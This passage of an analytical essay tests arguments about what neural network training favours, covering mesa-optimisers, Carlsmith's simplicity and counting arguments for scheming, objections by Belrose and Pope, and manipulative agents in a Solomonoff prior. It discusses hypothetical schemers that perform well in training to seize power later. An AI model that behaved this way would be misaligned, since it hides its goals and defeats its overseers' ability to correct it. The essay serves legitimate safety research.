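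The skull experiment can't isolate order as the cause, because the two networks also differed in who or what chose the changes and in whether they grew as they learned. In an older experiment, Woolley and Stanley used the evolutionary algorithm to reproduce finished Picbreeder images as fixed targets, without people guiding it. The resulting networks had more units and connections than the originals. This hints that aiming for a fixed target matters more than the choice between evolution and gradient descent, although a larger network isn't necessarily a more fractured one.

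### Whether messy internals hide a compact program

Furman accepts that most trained networks look messy, but denies that this is evidence against a compact program inside them. His example is a 2017 study by Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording, who applied neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a microprocessor that ran Atari games. They recorded the activity of its transistors and disabled them one at a time to see how the games changed. These methods failed to reveal how the processor works, although people had designed it and knew that it ran programs.

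Furman thinks hidden units look messy because the program in a network isn't organised unit by unit. He compares them to a transistor, which may help to calculate a score, draw a figure and play a sound, and so seems to have three unrelated jobs when recorded by itself. He regards the dials in modular addition as unusually easy to read, and he attributes this to heavy regularisation and a shallow network.

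The microprocessor example shows that a method can fail to find a program that exists, but a method's failure doesn't imply that there is a program to find. A lookup table of patternless answers or a large set of unrelated rules would also look messy. Without a precise definition of "effective program", any failed search could be blamed on the tools.

No finding can completely prove that something has no short description, so a hidden compact program always remains possible, but some results would make one less likely. The most useful would come from a method that reliably finds compact mechanisms when researchers have disguised them. For example, researchers could take the bred skull network, mix its units so that no single unit has a recognisable role, and adjust the next layer to keep the picture the same. If a method recovered the tidy structure there but found none in the trained network,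 that would be evidence that the trained network has no such structure. Jonas and Kording's methods would fail this kind of test, since they missed a program known to exist.

In a simple case, Schiffman's method recovered the known process behind the four-symbol sequences from three networks with nearly unrelated weights, while random three-dimensional subspaces failed the same tests. However, the experimenter must define a task before the method can find the directions that matter for it. A small core also limits only the number of dimensions that carry the information, and the steps that produce it could still be numerous and irregular.

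Separate failures would be another sign that a model uses different components to add different kinds of object. If one shared component does all the additions, damaging it should affect sums about both chickens and pencils, and retraining it on one kind should change the other. If researchers repeatedly found changes that affected only one kind, for many kinds of object and in whatever directions they changed the weights, the claim that the model has a single shared component would become hard to defend. A program could still generate all the separate parts from a common template, as in the parallel adder, so researchers would next need to look for a pattern among them.

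The skull networks come closest to providing such evidence, since changing the weights in random directions also revealed no shared symmetry. This counts against a single mechanism for both sides of that skull, but the experiment covers only three pictures. For modular addition, the evidence partly supports Furman, because 26 dials that could look like needless complexity follow one formula. Neither result can be applied to a large language model without examining that model.

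## Testing arguments about what training favours

Much of the debate about AI risk concerns systems that don't exist yet, so nobody can inspect their mechanisms. People argue instead from what training tends to favour, often saying that it favours whatever is simple. Writing these arguments out in steps makes it easier to check whether "simple" describes a function, a mechanism, a set of weights or something else, such as a goal.

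### Search as a short way to write a policy

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, ask when training will produce a network that runs a search of its own. They call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. Training is an optimiser because it searches through weights. They call a trained network a mesa-optimiser if it is also an optimiser, for example because it compares plans before acting. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle but isn't an optimiser, because it runs no search. The term therefore describes a mechanism, and they say explicitly that input-output behaviour doesn't determine whether it applies.

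A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. Their argument from compression goes roughly like this:

1. Some tasks demand a very complex policy.
2. Training is generally biased towards learned algorithms with lower complexity.
3. So on these tasks, other things being equal, training favours a highly compressed form of the policy.
4. A search is such a form, because the network stores how to look for a good action instead of storing the action for every situation.
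5. So on these tasks, training favours networks that search.

Their example is a network that trains on one long maze. Suppose the way out takes 10,000 turns, each left or right. Listing them takes 10,000 bits, while a path-finding program of 300 characters takes 2,400. A process that selects short programs would pick the path-finder, which would then solve other mazes as well.

"Complex" in the first step must mean that the policy is long when written out case by case, not that its shortest description is long. If a 2,400-bit search computes a policy, the policy has a description of at most 2,400 bits, however many situations it covers. The argument is coherent on this reading, and from the second step on it is about algorithms.

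The problem lies in the evidence for the second step. Hubinger and colleagues list several sources of simplicity bias. Limited network size, penalties on the weights and forced weight sharing all act on the weights. The other source is an implicit bias of the architecture, for which they cite experiments by Valle Pérez and colleagues, who recorded truth tables. They then conclude that a stronger bias towards simple solutions means a stronger incentive to find a compressed policy such as a mesa-optimiser. The truth tables record functions, so anyone who rests this conclusion on them is inferring something about mechanisms from evidence about functions. Hubinger and colleagues cite the experiments as one example among several and call their own work speculative, so this is a gap in the support more than a mistaken inference.

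A bias towards simple functions would favour the path-finder over a network that has memorised the 10,000 turns. The two agree on the training maze, but they compute different functions, because the memorising network gives the same path for every maze. The path-finder's function has the shorter description. But a large collection of rules about walls could also solve every maze. If it always chose the same path as the search, it would compute the same function, and no preference among functions could separate the two. The experiments therefore give some reason to expect a network that can solve new mazes, and much less reason to expect one that searches.

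The original conclusion also requires that, among mechanisms for the same function, training favours the one with the shortest description. The example with invented odds for the planner and the rule collection showed that volume alone doesn't guarantee this. Musat's theorem comes closest to supporting it, but the theorem concerns the network with the smallest weights, which training may not find.

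Hubinger and colleagues think a penalty on description length should favour search, while a penalty on running time should favour heuristics worked out during training. They conjecture that neither the smallest nor the shallowest Boolean circuit for a problem can be a mesa-optimiser. A program can run the same loop code a thousand times, but a circuit needs gates for every round. A single pass through an ordinary network resembles a circuit in this respect. If the conjecture is right and training favours mechanisms with few parts, simplicity would count against search in such a network. It is more plausible that simplicity favours search in systems that can save intermediate results and reuse weights. The paper also lists these abilities as a condition that favours mesa-optimisers.

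The paper has another argument for search that doesn't depend on simplicity at all. Suppose an environment has N kinds of situation, each of which needs a completely different policy. Training can supply P bits of selection, where one bit halves the set of candidates. Building a network that contributes x bits by searching in each situation costs f(x) bits, and training divides the rest among the N situations. Each situation then gets

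(P − f(x)) / N + x

If f(x) = x², for example, the total is highest at x = N/2, provided P is large enough. The best amount of search then contributes 5 bits with 10 kinds of situation and 50 bits with 100 kinds, so more varied tasks favour more search.

This argument relies on the assumption that nothing learned for one situation is useful in another, so evidence about simple functions neither supports nor weakens it. Heuristics violate that assumption, since a single rule about last digits applies to a tenth of all subtraction problems. Hubinger and colleagues call the formula a toy model with questionable simplifications, and this simplification biases it towards search.

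### Carlsmith on simple goals

A model could perform well in training because this helps it gain power later. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, calls this scheming and estimates its probability at about 25 percent if developers use standard methods to train goal-directed AIs that are sophisticated enough to scheme. Suppose training rewards a model for collecting gold coins. The model would do well if its goal were gold coins, something closely tied to them, or the reward itself. A schemer's long-term goal could be paperclips, staples or almost anything else, as long as collecting coins now helps it achieve that goal later.

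The simplicity argument for scheming, which Carlsmith takes largely from Evan Hubinger, has these steps:

1. Training selects for models with simpler algorithms.
2. A model that doesn't scheme needs a fairly specific goal to do well in training, but very many goals would lead a model to scheme.
3. So the simplest goal that leads to scheming is probably simpler than any goal that works without it.
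4. The rest of the model, meaning its knowledge of the world and its way of optimising, is equally complex either way.
5. So, other things being equal, training favours a schemer.

Carlsmith distinguishes several senses of "simple". *Re-writing simplicity* measures how short the code would be if someone rewrote the network's algorithm in a language such as Python. *Parameter simplicity* measures roughly how few of the network's weights the algorithm uses. Both describe mechanisms. People also call a hypothesis simple when they only mean that it had a high probability to begin with. Carlsmith calls this *trivial simplicity*, because it makes "simple things are likely" true by definition. The related *selection simplicity* measures how little work it takes to narrow a space down to some set, so the set of all schemers could be simple in this sense even if every individual schemer is complicated.

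The reason he finds most convincing for the first step is that an algorithm that uses fewer parameters leaves more free for other work that earns reward. This reason concerns the mechanism, so the argument doesn't switch to a different subject here. He also mentions the evidence that random networks favour simple functions, but only as a possible additional reason that he hasn't investigated in depth.

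Carlsmith suspects that the theoretical bound behind that evidence is close to empty, since any distribution can be used to give its own likely outcomes short codes. That is true for someone who already has the distribution, but the bound is more informative when the distribution itself has a short description. Dingle and colleagues showed the difference with their matrices. The random matrix heavily favoured some outputs, but those outputs weren't simple. Carlsmith regards the measurements using Lempel-Ziv complexity as more substantive.

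Using those measurements here would mean inferring simple goals from simple functions. The inference has some basis, because schemers and other models compute different functions. They may behave the same way throughout training, but they would act differently given a real chance to seize power. A bias towards simple functions could therefore favour one over the other, but it would have to act on the whole function. A simple goal makes the whole function simpler only if scheming adds no complexity elsewhere. Carlsmith doubts this, because a schemer also has to work out why earning reward serves its goal and when to stop cooperating, which may take extra parameters. The argument therefore depends on its fourth step much more than it seems to.

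He also tries to estimate how many parameters a schemer could save. Suppose at most 1 percent of a trillion-parameter model's capacity goes to concepts as complex as honesty, and the model knows at least 10,000 such concepts. Then each concept takes up at most about a million parameters. But a schemer also needs to understand honesty and reward, so it can save only on the parameters that specify which concept is its goal. If the model has 2⁵⁰ concepts, a 50-bit label is enough to pick out any of them. At one parameter per bit, the saving is at most about 50 parameters out of a trillion.

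Whether a saving of 50 bits is small depends on why training favours simplicity. If simplicity helps by freeing parameters for other work, the saving is negligible. If each extra bit halves a model's probability, as in Solomonoff's prior, the saving gives odds of about 10¹⁵ to 1 in favour of the scheming model. But if the machinery for scheming took 51 extra bits, the scheming model would be the less likely one, and a change of description language could also reverse the odds. For differences of this size, nobody can say with confidence which kind of model a simplicity bias would favour.

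Carlsmith has two further doubts that don't depend on the size of the saving. If training selected for the simplest long-term goal, it might produce a model that wants to maximise hydrogen even though training was all about gold coins, which he finds hard to believe. And if a simplicity bias helps learning because patterns in the world tend to be simple, that explanation doesn't extend to goals, since there is no true goal for the model to discover. Overall, he thinks schemers can probably have simpler goals, but that the advantage may be very small, and he expects the disadvantage of the extra reasoning to outweigh it.

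### Counting goals, functions and weight settings

The counting argument for scheming starts from the same variety of goals but leaves simplicity out:

1. To do well in training, models that don't scheme need fairly specific goals.
2. Schemers can do well with a very wide range of goals.
3. So more of the models that do well are schemers.
4. So, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

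Carlsmith calls this the strict version and gives more weight to a hazy one. In the hazy version, there seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming, so the possibility deserves serious attention unless there is a strong reason to think that training avoids them. He admits that this argument is informal and unprincipled. He hesitates over the strict version because training may favour some kinds of model over others. Similarly, if there are ten Chinese restaurants near Bob for every Mexican one, he may still eat Mexican food because he likes it better.

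The steps about variety count goals, but the conclusion requires counting something that training could plausibly pick with equal probability. Weight settings are the obvious candidate, and Carlsmith notes that a real computer has only finitely many of them. However, one goal may correspond to far more weight settings than another. Suppose 2¹⁰⁰ goals lead to scheming and each has a 2⁻⁷⁰⁰ share of the weight settings, while one non-scheming goal has a 2⁻⁵⁵⁰ share. The scheming goals' total share is 2⁻⁶⁰⁰, so the non-scheming model is 2⁵⁰ times as likely. If each scheming goal had a 2⁻⁶⁴⁰ share instead, schemers would be about 1,000 times as likely. The number of goals is therefore no help without knowing roughly how large each goal's share is.

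Hubinger and colleagues make a similar inference in 2019. They imagine an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. An agent that wants to reach red things does equally well in these mazes. They conclude that most learned optimisers that do well in training will have the wrong objective, because there are so many wrong objectives. This count of objectives shows that the training data don't determine the objective. Showing that most of these optimisers have the wrong one would also require the volume for each objective, which is missing here too.

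Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that the strict argument gives every goal the same probability. They say the same kind of reasoning would predict that networks overfit, getting the training examples right but failing on new ones. In the digit example, about a trillion functions agree with parity on the 60 training pairs, but only one of them is right on all of the other 40. If every function were equally likely, a network would be expected to do no better than chance on those 40. In Mingard and colleagues' experiments, the learner that picked functions at random did no better than chance, but many real networks do much better.

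This is a good objection to counting functions or goals as if they were equally likely, but it doesn't apply to counting weight settings. On the volume account, networks do well on new inputs precisely because so many weight settings compute simple functions. The overfitting example therefore shows that counting functions can be badly misleading, but not whether counting weight settings would favour schemers. Belrose and Pope are right that the number of goals alone is very weak evidence for scheming, and for the same reason the failure of that argument is hardly evidence against scheming.

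One respondent defends the hazy version by analogy with overfitting. On this view, people avoid overfitting now because they worked hard to find techniques that prevent it, and somebody who didn't know those techniques would have been right to expect trouble. Since nobody yet knows how to prevent scheming, we should expect to run into it. The sampling experiments only partly support the claim about overfitting. ReLU networks with random weights already favour simple functions, without any technique aimed at overfitting. But tanh networks with widely spread weights do significantly worse on new inputs when the target is simple, so success does depend on people's choices. Another respondent agrees that the strict version fails and considers the hazy one better but still weak, because arguments of the same form give wrong predictions elsewhere in deep learning.

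*counting arguments in ai safety* describes the general pattern of a counting argument as drawing from a space with many more Xs than Ys and expecting an X unless there is a strong reason to expect a Y. In its example, the space consists of the goals a superintelligent AI might have, and very few of them are compatible with human survival. Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, compares such arguments to a creationist one, which counts the possible proteins, notes that very few of them work, and concludes that nothing could find a working one at random. Training doesn't pick networks at random, just as evolution doesn't pick proteins at random.

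That comparison is fair to the crudest versions of the argument. But the version Carlsmith examines counts only models that have already done well in training, so it allows for a great deal of selection. Experiments suggest that, among functions that fit the training data, training picks each one roughly in proportion to its volume in weight space, so a random draw from the weight settings that fit isn't an absurd model of this last stage. However, these experiments used small networks that classify inputs, and the results may not extend to large models that pursue goals. A convincing version of the argument would need an estimate of the total volume of schemers among networks that do well, and some evidence that training follows volume in large models that pursue goals.

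### Training as an approximation to Solomonoff induction

Furman's essay of January 2026 is a recent case for the view that deep learning searches for simple programs. It can be put in four steps:

1. Networks do well on new inputs even though they are large enough to memorise their training data.
2. Where researchers have traced a network's computation clearly, they have found algorithms built from reusable parts.
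3. A search for simple programs that explain the data would account for both facts.
4. So deep learning may well be a practical search of this kind, with results similar to those of Solomonoff induction.

He cites a 2017 experiment by Zhang and colleagues for the first step. An image classifier that did well with real labels could also fit random labels almost perfectly, so its limited size can't be what stops it from memorising. He cites Chris Olah and colleagues for the second step. They traced an image network's dog-head detector to units that respond to eyes, snouts, fur and tongues. The same network uses its edge detectors for many different objects.

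Furman uses "program" to mean a solution composed of simple pieces, each of which takes only a few inputs. This definition doesn't limit the number of pieces, so it includes every Boolean circuit built from two-input gates, even one with a separate branch for every input pattern. Finding reusable parts therefore doesn't establish that the whole program is short, and Furman doesn't claim that it does. He says the evidence from inside networks doesn't show a consistent bias towards simplicity, and he presents the whole view as a hypothesis.

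One reader objected that the core claim concerns the learned function. That is right about the first step, because how well a network does on new inputs depends only on its outputs. But as Furman replied, gradient descent can only adjust the implementation it has, so training could favour some mechanisms directly, and an experiment that records only outputs could miss this. His hypothesis is therefore worth testing, but the success of networks on new inputs can't confirm the part about mechanisms.

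The same reader asked whether the neural network equivalent of Solomonoff's prior might be the probability that random weights compute a given function. Furman guessed that this could be about 80 percent of the answer. His main exception was pseudorandom functions, which look random although a short program generates them. A Bayesian learner would give them some probability, because some settings of the weights compute them, but he thinks gradient descent would practically never find those settings. The reader added that architecture seems to affect how well networks do on new inputs, which would be odd if every network had the same universal prior.

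"Training approximates Solomonoff induction" is therefore too loose to carry every property from one to the other. The upper bound on the probability of complex functions carries over to random networks. The guarantee that every simple function gets a substantial share does not. Nor does Solomonoff's disregard for running time, which matters most for a worry about the prior itself:

1. Solomonoff induction weights programs by their length, no matter how long they run.
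2. A short program could simulate a universe with simple laws for long enough that intelligent agents arise in it.
3. These agents might work out that somebody is using the program's output to make predictions. They could give correct predictions for a while, as part of a plan to influence the world outside.
4. If such a program is about as short as an honest one, the predictions depend partly on what the agents want.
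5. Training approximates Solomonoff induction.
6. So a trained network may contain agents that manipulate its predictions.

Carlsmith mentions a version of this in a footnote, where an unlimited search for the shortest program with a given output selects a schemer. He doubts that such unbounded arguments deserve much weight and sets them aside. Hubinger and colleagues, citing a 2016 post by Paul Christiano on the universal prior, write that a search for the shortest source code could plausibly produce an optimiser. They add that this is less clear for realistic training.

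Up to the fourth step, the argument is only about programs. Even for programs, the agents couldn't mislead the learner often. If the honest program is 1,000 bits long, the learner's total error is at most about 1,000 bits more than that program's, and every confident false prediction counts toward that limit. The limit is only partly reassuring, because a single false prediction at the right moment could still do a lot of harm.

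The argument fails when it is extended to neural networks. Experiments on truth tables can't show that training gives weight to long-running simulations, and a network couldn't run one. A single pass through a network with a trillion weights, each used once, takes about two trillion multiplications and additions. Writing out intermediate steps allows many more passes, but far too few to simulate a universe until life evolves. A defender of the argument would have to show that manipulative agents can also arise in short programs that run quickly. A network that has learned about people and plans might contain such an agent, but then the argument no longer needs simulated universes. It becomes the argument about scheming and depends on all of that argument's premises.

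### Taking heuristics as a refutation

The same confusion can run in the opposite direction. Researchers have found thousands of small rules in networks that do arithmetic or play Othello, and one might take this to show that training has no bias towards simplicity:

1. If training favoured simplicity, trained networks would be simple inside.
2. Some trained networks contain thousands of small rules.
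3. So training doesn't favour simplicity.

The experiments behind the simplicity bias measured which functions networks learned, not the mechanisms that computed them, so the argument's first step relies on a claim that those experiments did not test. A set of 110 rules can compute subtraction exactly, so a complex mechanism can compute a simple function.

A more serious objection is that mistakes change the function a model computes. Even if Llama3-8B's mistakes in subtraction had no pattern, listing them with the wrong answers would take only about 26,000 bits. A table of random answers between 0 and 300 for the same 45,451 problems would take about 374,000 bits. The model's function may therefore be far more complex than subtraction but still far simpler than nearly every other function on those inputs.

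Evidence against the bias toward simple functions would be networks that regularly learn a complex function when a much simpler one fits the training data just as well. The tanh networks with widely spread weights behave a little like this. Parity is also a problem if simplicity is measured by description length, because it is hard for networks to learn even though a one-line program can compute it. Neither case depends on how many rules the network contains.

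### Heuristics that behave like a goal

Another mistaken inference offers reassurance about risk:

1. Pursuing a goal requires a search through plans.
2. This network consists of heuristics and doesn't search.
3. So it won't behave as if it had a goal.

If "pursuing a goal" means running a search, the first step is true by definition, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because it is about behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish the *mesa-objective*, which a search inside the network uses, from the *behavioural objective*, which an ideal observer would infer from the system's actions alone. Even a system that doesn't search has a behavioural objective, though it may be trivial.

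Simple rules are enough for perfect play in noughts and crosses, so a program that follows a list of rules could choose the same move in every position as one that searches every continuation. Both would block every threat and take every winning chance. An opponent would have as much reason to say that the rule-follower is trying to win as to say it of the searching program, and would lose to both equally often. The same is true of the planner and the rule collection in the maze.

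If a network relies on heuristics, its behaviour can be expected to break down in unfamiliar situations. A search can work out a new action on the spot, whereas rules that training tuned on familiar cases may not fit a new one. The parity networks that had learned each count separately failed in roughly this way. If a network's rules stop working outside its training data, it may be less dangerous there, or merely unpredictable. But whether its outputs do break down needs testing, because a large enough set of rules can cover many situations. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search leads to coherent objectives, but concede that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for them.

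### Conclusions that depend on the mechanism

If two networks give the same output for every possible input, they do the same good and the same harm for as long as their weights stay fixed. If a schemer matched an honest model on every input, including those that offer a real chance to seize power, it would never take such a chance, and its hidden goal would make no difference to anyone who used it.

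Further training could still make two networks with the same input-output function behave differently, because gradients depend on the mechanism. A penalty on running time could also favour one over the other. Carlsmith suggests putting models under more time pressure, since a schemer has to do extra reasoning to reach the same output. Damaging individual parts or changing the weights can affect each network differently, and an inspector may find it easy to verify one but practically impossible to verify the other.

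Mechanisms matter for risk mainly because nobody can check every input in practice, and a network's mechanism is evidence about what it will do on inputs that nobody has tried. In another example from Hubinger and colleagues, pressing a button always turns on a lamp after ten seconds. An agent that wants to press the button and an agent that wants the lamp to be lit behave identically in that room. They would behave differently in a room where the button is broken but the lamp has a second switch. Someone who could read the objective from the network could predict this without building the second room.

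| Argument | What it calls simple | Evidence offered | Premise still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training favours learned search (Hubinger and colleagues) | The learned algorithm | Limits and penalties on weights, experiments on functions | Among mechanisms for one function, training favours the shortest |
| Simple goals favour scheming, as Carlsmith sets it out | The goal | Many goals lead to scheming, and spare parameters earn reward | Scheming adds no complexity elsewhere in the model |
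| Counting argument for scheming | Nothing (it counts goals) | Many goals lead to scheming | Schemers have more total volume, and training follows volume |
| Overfitting as a counterexample (Belrose and Pope) | Nothing (it targets equal weighting) | Networks do well on new inputs | To count against scheming itself: schemers have little volume |
| Deep learning searches for simple programs (Furman) | The program inside the network | Success on new inputs, reusable parts | The whole program is short, as well as its pieces |
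| Solomonoff's prior contains manipulators, so networks may too | A program of any running time | A universe with simple laws has a short description | Such agents also arise in short programs that run quickly |
| Heuristics refute simplicity bias | The mechanism | Thousands of small rules | The rules compute a complex function where a simpler one fits |
| Heuristics rule out goal-directed behaviour | Nothing | No search inside the network | The rules fail in the situations that matter |
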